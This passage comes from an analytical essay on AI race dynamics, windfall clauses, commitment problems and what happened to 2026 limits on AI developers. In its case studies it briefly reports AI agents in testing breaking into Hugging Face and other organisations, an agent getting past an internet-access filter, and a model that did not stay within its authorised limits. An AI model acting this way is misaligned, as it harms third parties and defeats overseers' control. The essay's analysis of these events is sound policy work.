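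Robert Powell analysed the problem behind this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He showed that two countries can end up at war even if each knows everything about the other's strength and aims. Suppose they are arguing over something worth 100. Each now has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10, so each expects 40 from fighting. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 55 to 45.

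Now suppose one country will soon be strong enough to win a war with 90% probability. It would then expect 80 from a war, so it would no longer accept 55, and the weaker country could hope for 20 at most. The weaker country can foresee this, so it does better to fight now for an expected 40. The rising country would promise to keep to the 55–45 split, but the promise is worthless because the country will later gain by breaking it.

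Patell and Guest call the AI version of this the power shift problem. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might be trivial once it had powerful AI. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and other governments might no longer be strong enough to punish the United States. If powerful AI made the country much richer, even a huge sum of money might not matter to it.

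Their model shows how much this weakens each kind of signal. Suppose each side would lose 10 in an early war, and dominating its adversary would be worth 60 to an aggressive United States but nothing to a restrained one. To tie its hands, the United States would have to stand to lose at least 60 by breaking its promise. If a ruined reputation were a loss of only 20, an aggressive government would promise restraint, wait until its AI was ready, and then break its word.

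Sunk costs would not help in this case. A restrained government would spend up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to 70, because it would avoid the war and also dominate its adversary. The spending therefore could not reassure the adversary. Instalment costs have the same defect. Reducible costs can work, but like tied hands they have to be at least as large as the gain from domination.

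A promise can also fail because intentions change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A new president may be more aggressive than the one who made the promise, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Suppose the adversary would lose 100 units of value if dominated and 10 if it went to war. Even if the adversary were certain that the present government was sincere, it would prefer war if it saw more than a 10% chance that the government would turn aggressive later.

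The practical measures that Patell and Guest think the United States could start soon are fairly modest. American diplomats could keep repeating their assurances. Private assurances are easy to give even when they are insincere, but regular meetings would give adversaries fresh evidence about American intentions and help the United States find out whether they believed its assurances. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint.

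Congress could also insist that the president consult it before a first strike, which would make it politically riskier to launch one alone. The wording would need care, because one earlier bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with an AI-designed weapon might need no soldiers and be over sooner. Patell and Guest don't think any one of these measures would be enough, but they hope several together might be.

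A stronger approach, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, would make domination impossible instead of merely costly. For example, American AI systems might lack the abilities needed for it, or refuse to help even if the government asked. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. An adversary would also need to know that no secret systems existed. And a system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

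Patell and Guest's most speculative ideas depend on machinery that acts without a political decision. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Under "automatic degradation", an American first strike would trigger the destruction or locking of important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres. They compare this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a deadlocked Council could not stop them. Automatic degradation would need sensors that neither side could fool, since a false alarm could leave a country defenceless. Patell and Guest also discuss escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets that it would lose if it broke its promise.

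### How uncertainty helps

These difficulties are worst if adversaries are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think it is more realistic that adversaries will doubt both, and will also doubt that such an advantage is possible. In the example, an adversary attacks if it sees more than a 10% chance of domination. If it were certain of the advantage, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of misuse was below 10%. If it saw a 50% chance that the advantage was possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if so, the United States would only have to convince it that the chance of misuse was below 40%.

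The promise is no more believable in the second case, but adversaries don't need to rely on it as much. Those who expect to catch up within a few years also need restraint only until then.

This is probably the strongest part of Patell and Guest's case, but it has two weaknesses. First, adversaries may become more confident that a decisive advantage is possible as AI improves, so a promise that was good enough in 2026 might not be good enough later. Second, some of the reassuring measures could have the same effect on adversaries. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that the United States expected to have such weapons soon. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

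Similarly, a weak limit can be enough to stop a developer that is unsure whether its research will work. In the earlier example, preparing and acting cost 120 in total. A developer that was sure of earning 200 without a ban would start building unless it thought the ban was at least 40% likely to apply. If it thought the research had only a 70% chance of working, it would be deterred by a ban it considered 14% likely to apply. Even a joint statement without enforcement might be that credible. Once the developer had built, it would stop only if it thought the ban was at least 64% likely to apply, or 75% if it had since learned that the research would work.

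## Limits on the winner's gain when developers race

When several developers are racing for the same prize, limiting what the winner can keep might make the race safer even if the limit is too generous to make any of them drop out. A developer that would do almost as well by coming second has less reason to skip safety work in order to come first.

### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could go without precautions. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

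A team's enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's victory would be for it compared with a disaster. If the team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, it values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, or 0.2 when e is 0.8.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the runner-up. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the result for this case:

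s = Δ/e

The runner-up can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level and Δ is its lead. It would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the share of the payoff it loses when the leader wins safely. It stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s at Δ/e, or chooses full safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

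With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could win with safety just under 0.3 and expect a payoff of almost 0.3, instead of the 0.1 it would get by losing. With a lead of 0.4, the leader could choose safety of 0.5 without giving the runner-up a reason to cut its own safety to win.

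More teams make the race more dangerous, because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the average chance of disaster is 23% with two teams and 45% with five. Information also increases the danger, a result that the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own.

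### Sharing the prize

The windfall clause was originally about fairness. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues wanted the pledged money to benefit humanity at large, for example by supporting people who had lost their jobs to automation. Their provisional rates rise with the company's profits, as income tax rates rise with income.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share the company gives away within this band |
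|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Bova and colleagues added the clause to the model of the race. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner has pledged to donate, and let w be how bad the donation seems to the firms, on the same scale as enmity. When w = 0, the firms value a donated dollar as much as a dollar the winner keeps, and when w = 1, the donation is worth no more to them than a disaster.

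The winner now values a safe victory at 1 − τw. A loser values it at 1 − τw − (1 − τ)e, because its enmity applies only to what the winner keeps. Dividing both by 1 − τw gives the original race again, with enmity multiplied by

λ = (1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

The winner's safety is therefore

s = Δ/(λe)

up to a maximum of 1. Take the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, and suppose the firms pledge half the prize to causes with w = 0.4. Then λ is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and enmity falls to 0.5. Safety rises from 0.25 to 0.40, so the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 60%.

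| Share pledged | Safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 83% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader gains from the clause even though it has to give money away, because it is much more likely to survive to keep the rest. In this example, the leader would do best by pledging 83%, the smallest share that makes the race fully safe.

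O'Keefe and colleagues proposed much lower rates. In their illustration, a company that makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, owes $488 billion, or slightly less than 10% of its profits. Using that share in the example raises safety only from 0.25 to 0.27. Even a company that earned the whole world's product would give away less than half. The original clause would need to be far stricter to improve safety much, though it might do a lot for fairness.

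The effect also depends on who benefits from the money. If the firms regarded the donation as worthless (w = 1), λ would be 1 and the clause would shrink the winner's payoff and the loser's in the same proportion, so safety would not change, however much they pledged. A government that took part of the winner's profits and spent it on something no developer cared about would therefore not make this race safer.

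Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI firms and give them more power. Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers feel the same about the donation, but this would be wrong if the winner's managers controlled it. If those managers valued that control as much as profit, and the losing firms disliked it as much as they disliked the winner keeping the money, safety in the example would stay at 0.25. If managers preferred controlling a huge charity to earning profits for shareholders, the clause would give them more reason to race.

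### Would the leader stay in?

No firm wants to sign such a pledge alone and lose investors to rivals that have not signed. Bova and colleagues address this problem by making the clause apply only if every competitor signs, as in an assurance contract. But a firm that signed while it knew little about its chances might want to leave once it learned it was ahead.

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw. They compare an early clause, which firms choose before they know anyone's capabilities, with a late one, which they choose afterwards. For each, they ask how bad the donation could seem (w) before firms refused a clause strong enough to make the race fully safe. For two firms with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 2, the limit on w is about 0.4 for an early clause. For a late one it is at least 0.5, provided the leader isn't already fully safe. Firms tolerate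 the least attractive donations when the race is most dangerous, because they then have the most to gain from safety.

However, this comparison shows only that a leader would often accept some clause after learning its position, though it might still reject the one it had signed. In the worked example, where half the prize is pledged, a leader whose advantage turned out to be more than 0.64 would be better off without the clause, because it would already be safe enough to prefer keeping the money.

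In the two-firm case, if the firms had pledged everything and w was 0.4, the leader would want to withdraw 72% of the time. Most of these withdrawals would not make the race more dangerous, because 56% of the time the leader is so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway. But the good causes would lose the money. In a closer race, with five firms, capabilities from 0 to 1 and enmity of 0.8, the leader would want to withdraw only about 4% of the time. The conclusion is sound for close races, where the clause improves safety most, but too optimistic about money reaching good causes when one firm is far ahead.

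"Late" here means better informed, not that the firms have already invested. The model has no preparation cost or alternative value, so it can't show how the two conditions for stopping a developer change once the developer has built its data centres. Past spending might still matter by raising enmity. A developer with huge computing contracts could go bankrupt if a rival won, so it might see losing as almost as bad as a disaster. If enmity in the worked example were 1 instead of 0.8, the same clause would raise safety only to 0.32.

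### Would the winner pay?

Firms agree to both the early and the late clause before the race is over. Once a firm has won without a disaster, paying the share it promised no longer makes anyone safer. In the worked example, the winner gets a payoff of 0.8 if it pays half the prize and 1 if it breaks its promise. This is the same as the flood-plain problem. Firms that expect the winner to break its promise will race as if they had signed nothing.

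The clause still raises safety if firms only partly believe that the winner will pay, but by less. If every firm puts the probability of payment at q, the pledged share τ becomes qτ in the formula. With q at 50%, the clause raises safety from 0.25 to 0.30, instead of to 0.40 when firms are certain of payment.

The promise is easy to make because a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year, the promise would have an expected cost of about $650 million today, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that American law permits this, because courts judge a donation by how it looked when managers agreed to it. They compare the promise with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion. But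 a company that won would owe hundreds of billions of dollars, and the low odds that had made the promise cheap would no longer matter.

O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry that firms would escape their obligations through loopholes or creative accounting, or break the contract outright. Careful drafting could help with loopholes, but they doubt that the clause alone could deal with a firm that deliberately ignored its obligations. Bova and colleagues add that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, the same shift in power that makes American promises of restraint hard to believe.

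The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made a related objection in 2020, which appears in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. A company that owed $10 trillion for a single year could rationally spend almost that much on lawyers to avoid paying. If the clause's drafters had spent $10 million, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike puts the ratio in McDonald's British libel case against two campaigners at less than a thousand to one. A reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, so the trillionth dollar would add very little. That is probably right, but a company could find a loophole, if there was one, for far less than a trillion dollars.

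*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student who considers only English law, raises a more detailed objection. English courts usually award damages for breach of contract. If a company broke its promise shortly before the windfall, the court would have to estimate profits that did not yet exist. A judge might consider it remote speculation that one firm was about to earn more than 1% of gross world product, and award almost nothing.

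A court can order a company to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. But it won't do so if the promise was a pure gift, and it may refuse if it thinks damages would be enough. It also won't force a company to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith. A developer could therefore sell its most promising AI business for shares in a company that had never signed the clause, then pass those shares on to its own shareholders. The shareholders would still get the windfall, and the people trying to enforce the clause would have to prove bad faith.

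These gaps make it attractive to break the contract because doing so costs less than keeping it, which lawyers call efficient breach. If a developer owed 10% of its windfall but saw only a 60% chance of losing in court, it would expect to pay no more than 6%, plus legal fees. The law student suggests letting a panel of experts decide the damages, but the developer would probably insist on appointing sceptics. The contract could also state that both sides consider a windfall realistic, though a court might well strike this out as a penalty. A promise to hand over a special class of shares might work better, because courts are more willing to enforce promises of something unique.

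These objections matter most just before the profits appear. A court would be unlikely to call a windfall speculative once it was in the company's accounts. The objections also apply less to a government, which can tax a company without showing that it gave the company anything in return. But a government would still have to choose to collect, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that one advantage of the clause is that it doesn't need a political majority.

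### How a smaller prize affects speed

Developers in a race also choose how fast to go. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers N labs, each of which decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

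Suppose a lab considers finishing a month later. This gives safety research more time, and if every lab did the same, the total hazard would fall by V. One lab's delay reduces it by only V/N. The lab also has to wait a month longer for its money, which costs it r, and its chance of winning the prize falls, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). Multiplying everything by N shows that the lab accepts the delay if

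V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's main example has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 7.5% a month and a prize that makes up half the industry's value. The right-hand side is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A lab will delay by a month only if the same delay by every lab would reduce the hazard by more than 8.3 percentage points. A rule designed to benefit the labs as a group would accept the delay for any reduction above 0.25 percentage points, because one of them wins the prize no matter when they finish.

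If an outside limit halves the prize and leaves B unchanged, the prize's share of the industry's value falls from a half to a third, because the industry as a whole is also worth less. The threshold drops to 0.75% + 5%, or about 5.8%. If the labs saw only an even chance that anyone would apply the limit, the threshold would drop only to about 7.2%.

| | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
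|---|---|---|---|
| Full prize | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Half the prize | 5.8% | 11–50% | 53–75% |
| A third of the prize | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| No prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The ranges for half the prize lie between Gan's results for thresholds of 5.0% and 8.3%. With these figures, a limit would have to take away a large part of the prize to make the race much safer, but it wouldn't have to be a ban.

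To slow a race, a limit on the winner's gain would have to narrow the gap between winning and losing. A tax that took the same percentage of both Π and B would leave π unchanged, so the labs would race just as fast. A worthless donation would have the same result in the Armstrong model. A limit that applies only to extraordinary profits, such as the windfall clause, is therefore better suited to slowing a race than a general tax on AI companies.

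Gan assumed the inputs, so the percentages are not forecasts. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months that the labs take at full speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the prize's share of the industry and then set κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the threshold for a month's delay is only 1.7%, and halving the prize lowers it to about 1.4%. The limit then has a smaller effect because more of the pressure comes from each lab ignoring the danger to the others. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed.

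The difference between one lab's restraint and a common rule depends less on the exact figures, though its size still varies with them. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement if all three made the same cut. Gan expects the White House Accord to leave the race as fast as before because it sets no limit on speed.

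### When fewer resources make a race more dangerous

A government could also try to slow the race by limiting developers' resources, for example by rationing computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that this can backfire. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share of what it has into speed.

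Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. The size of the market determines whether it also makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they expect it to do them more harm than good and race anyway. Dziuda explains in a summary by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

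The effect of extra resources reverses at this critical size. With only a few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Restricting resources would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous, whereas in a crowded race the same restriction would make it safer. A government would therefore have to know which kind of race it was facing. That depends on both the number of firms and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

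Gan's model fixes the share of computing power that each lab spends on safety, so it can't show this effect. It may also make limits on the prize look better than they are. A limit on what the winner keeps would leave developers with the same resources during the race, but a limit on what they earn during the race could reduce their safety budgets. The windfall clause mostly avoids this danger because it requires no payment until profits are enormous.

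The two models also give different predictions about how competitors respond when one firm slows down alone. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partway when one lab almost stops, and their response to a small slowdown depends on the prize. With three labs, they would slow down if the prize were worth more than three times B and speed up if it were worth less. The prize in Gan's main example is exactly three times B. Halving it would reduce the pressure on every lab to race, but if one lab then slowed down slightly more than the others, its rivals would speed up.

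## What happened to limits on AI developers after they had invested

By December 2026 there were enough cases to compare the theory with what developers and governments did, though none is a clean test. In a clean test, an outsider would announce a limit, a developer would invest heavily knowing about it, and the developer would later have the chance to take the contested action anyway. Several of the best-known limits were developers' own promises, so they test the theory only indirectly.

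| Limit | Who set it | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on OpenAI investors' returns (2019) | OpenAI (self-imposed) | Its nonprofit board and two state attorneys general | OpenAI removed it in 2025 |
| Pledge to pause development (2023) | Anthropic (self-imposed) | Anthropic's own board | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| Duties on high-risk AI (2024) | European Union | National regulators | The EU postponed them in July 2026 |
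| Copyright in books | US Congress | Authors and publishers, through the courts | Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and kept its models |
| Pauses in training and a shelved release (2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic (self-imposed) | The companies themselves | Both held back, mostly for weeks |
| Export controls on two Claude models (June 2026) | US Commerce Department | The same department, with criminal penalties behind it | Anthropic complied the same day, and the department lifted them after 18 days |
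| White House commitments (2023) | The White House and the companies | Nobody | Companies showed that they had met about half |
| White House Accord (2026) | The White House and the companies | Nobody | No deadline had passed by early December |

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for those in the first round. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. This resembled a windfall clause, but it applied from the start and covered everything above a fixed multiple.

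In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

How much the nonprofit gave up depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. Suppose the caps on all investors had added up to $1 trillion. If the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps, while a 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. If it were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the caps, but a 26% stake would be worth $2.6 trillion before any extra shares. With these invented figures, the nonprofit does better without the caps until the company is worth about $1.35 trillion. Above that it does worse, and those are the cases where a limit on investors' gains would have mattered most.

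Altman said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many companies. The other explanation is that investors had made part of their funding depend on the change. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, said it could cut its planned investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

OpenAI's need for new investment explains the loss of its profit caps better than sunk cost does. It could have kept both the caps and the money earlier investors had already put in, but new investors could refuse to invest. As a result, a charity lost its claim on the largest profits.

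The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have challenged the change in court. Instead, they negotiated conditions, including continued control by the nonprofit, and let it go ahead. They may have been reluctant to damage a valuable company, but they may also have thought the new terms fair, which was a reasonable view given the company's value in 2025.

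### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety plans and regular reports on risk. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

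Anthropic's stated reasons were that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had become hostile to regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping while its rivals carried on would help nobody. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried in the same article that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

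Like the windfall clause, the pledge demanded little at first, when no model was close to the thresholds, and became a burden as soon as it might apply. Anthropic had also just raised $30 billion, and its investors were unlikely to welcome a long pause. A newly founded company with nothing invested would have faced the same rivals and could have made the same decision, so time inconsistency may not explain what happened, even though the case looks like an example of it.

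Competition, including the need to keep raising money, probably explains the change better than past spending does, because Anthropic's new policy makes an exception for a significant lead. If past spending had driven the change, a lead would have made no difference, since the money would be spent either way. The exception does fit the model that Armstrong and colleagues built, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger.

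People noticed the change because the old pledge was fairly clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria, drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

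Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like a pause, and often left it unclear who would decide. Some measured their own risk against what competitors were doing, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry. The researchers also found that companies had weakened some commitments in later versions of their policies without explaining why. The researchers scored the companies' written policies, and a company might behave better or worse than its policy.

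A company that has said only that it "may consider" pausing cannot break its word, so any list of broken promises will contain mostly companies that promised something definite. Anthropic's reversal therefore does not show that its competitors were more reliable.

### Europe moves its deadline

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It placed duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amending law took effect that moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

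This limit came from outside and carried real penalties, but the body that announced it gave way before penalizing anyone. The European Commission explained that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That is believable, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But governments also wanted European companies to catch up with American ones, and the late standards gave them a good reason to do what industry was already asking for.

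The case provides little evidence about the largest developers, because the duties fall mainly on companies that build or use AI for particular decisions. The duties also restrict how a company may operate, not how much it may earn. In the same amendment, the EU tightened another part of the law by banning AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent.

The postponement changed the incentive to act early. Under the original Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is mostly exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Companies should now have up to 16 more months to release systems that qualify for this exemption. Companies that had already spent money on complying get nothing back, and they may wait longer before preparing for the next European deadline.

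### Paying for the books

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books while building its models. Copyright law forbade this before the company spent anything, and authors could enforce the law in court. A group of them sued in 2024.

In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, ruled that training AI on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that downloading and keeping a pirated library was not. The authors could claim up to $150,000 for each book if they proved that Anthropic had broken the law wilfully. The case covered roughly 480,000 books, so a jury could have awarded up to about $72 billion. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a book.

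Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its trained models, because the settlement did not require it to delete or retrain any of them. In effect, the company paid money for breaking the ban on copying, after it had built a business worth far more than the payment. It had raised $13 billion from investors days before announcing the settlement.

The payment could not have given Anthropic a reason to delete the models. Anthropic owed the money for copying the books, and deleting the models would not have reduced the amount. A penalty for past conduct is a sunk cost by the time a developer decides what to do next. A court could have made deletion worthwhile only by penalizing continued use of the models, and Alsup's ruling on fair use made that unlikely.

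Breaking the law still probably cost Anthropic more than buying the books would have. Anthropic could have bought and scanned them, as it later did with millions of printed copies, and Alsup found this lawful. At an assumed $30 each, seven million books would have cost $210 million, a seventh of the $1.5 billion settlement. A developer that expected to pay that much would have bought the books, so the settlement should discourage the next developer from using pirated ones, even though it left Anthropic's finished models untouched.

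### Stopping after the money was spent

In the summer of 2026, two developers stopped some of their most valuable work, though no government had ordered them to. The immediate cause at OpenAI was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

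On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The paused training, which rewards a model for completing tasks, was meant to prepare the latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations.

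OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This pause covered all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

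These decisions show that developers with enormous sunk costs can stop, which is consistent with the theory. How much the companies gave up is a more useful question.

OpenAI probably lost little from the August pause. In Gan's illustrative model of three racing labs, finishing a month later reduces a lab's expected gains by about 2.75%, so a two-week delay would reduce them by about 1.4%. The true loss may have been smaller, because Anthropic was also holding back and OpenAI could use idle machines to serve customers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the delayed run.

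Shelving GPT-6.1 is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds because OpenAI reportedly plans to reuse its base model, the large and expensive model that a developer refines in further training. Suppose the base model cost $8 billion and the further training $2 billion. OpenAI would lose $2 billion and some months of sales by shelving this version, but the whole $10 billion if it also had to abandon the base model. The alternative value of the preparations was therefore high, and the theory predicts that such a developer is fairly easy to stop.

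OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Few companies would buy an agent that ignores the limits of its task, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, had begun investigating the leading developers, and a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Fear of new rules could therefore have had some of the effect of an outside limit, but that effect cannot be separated from the effect of OpenAI's worry about its own product.

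Anthropic's August pause came six months after it dropped its pledge to pause. The company was evidently willing to interrupt particular work for a few weeks, whatever its policy on longer stops. But neither company has yet faced the situation the original pledge was meant to cover, a long halt that a competitor could use to overtake it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example of a government stopping a developer that had already invested came in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had published the safety report on the two models three days earlier.

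The department relied on export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes this as the first known use of export controls of its kind. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

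Anthropic complied within hours. Kahn (2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*) reports that it disabled all access to both models late that Friday. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic shut out American customers too, presumably because it could not sort users by nationality overnight.

By then Anthropic had already paid to train both models, but this gave it no reason to resist. American law punishes wilful breaches of export controls with up to 20 years in prison, so no plausible revenue from the models could have made defiance worthwhile. Complying was also fairly cheap, because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available and could use the same machines.

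Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls (statement reproduced in Willison 2026), and began restoring access the next day. The government may have lifted them so quickly because it decided they were doing too much damage to an American company and its customers, as the flood-plain argument would predict, or because Anthropic had dealt with the weakness that caused the alarm. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, the government did not publicly disclose the order.

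No one had announced this limit before Anthropic invested, so it could not have affected what the company built, but it may affect what developers build next. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Washington restricted or delayed access to leading models twice within five weeks that summer. Developers now have reason to think a similar order is possible, so they can expect to earn less from a model that alarms the government.

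Investment also gives developers a reason to want clearer rules. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the order a probable "misunderstanding" but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. By November, Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

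The bill would also require the department to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the weakness in Fable 5 was as narrow as Anthropic believed, the June order would probably have failed this test.

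Anthropic is in much the same position as the owner of a finished mine who fears that the government will change the terms. A court hearing would protect Anthropic against a sudden, poorly justified order and might make it more willing to invest. But a judge needs evidence and time, so a hearing would also delay the response to a real danger, and a model that can carry out cyberattacks could do a lot of harm in a few days.

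### What companies did about the 2023 commitments

Public promises without penalties are the kind of limit with the longest record. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and telling the public what models can and cannot do. They outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor cancelled, but nobody was responsible for checking that companies kept them.

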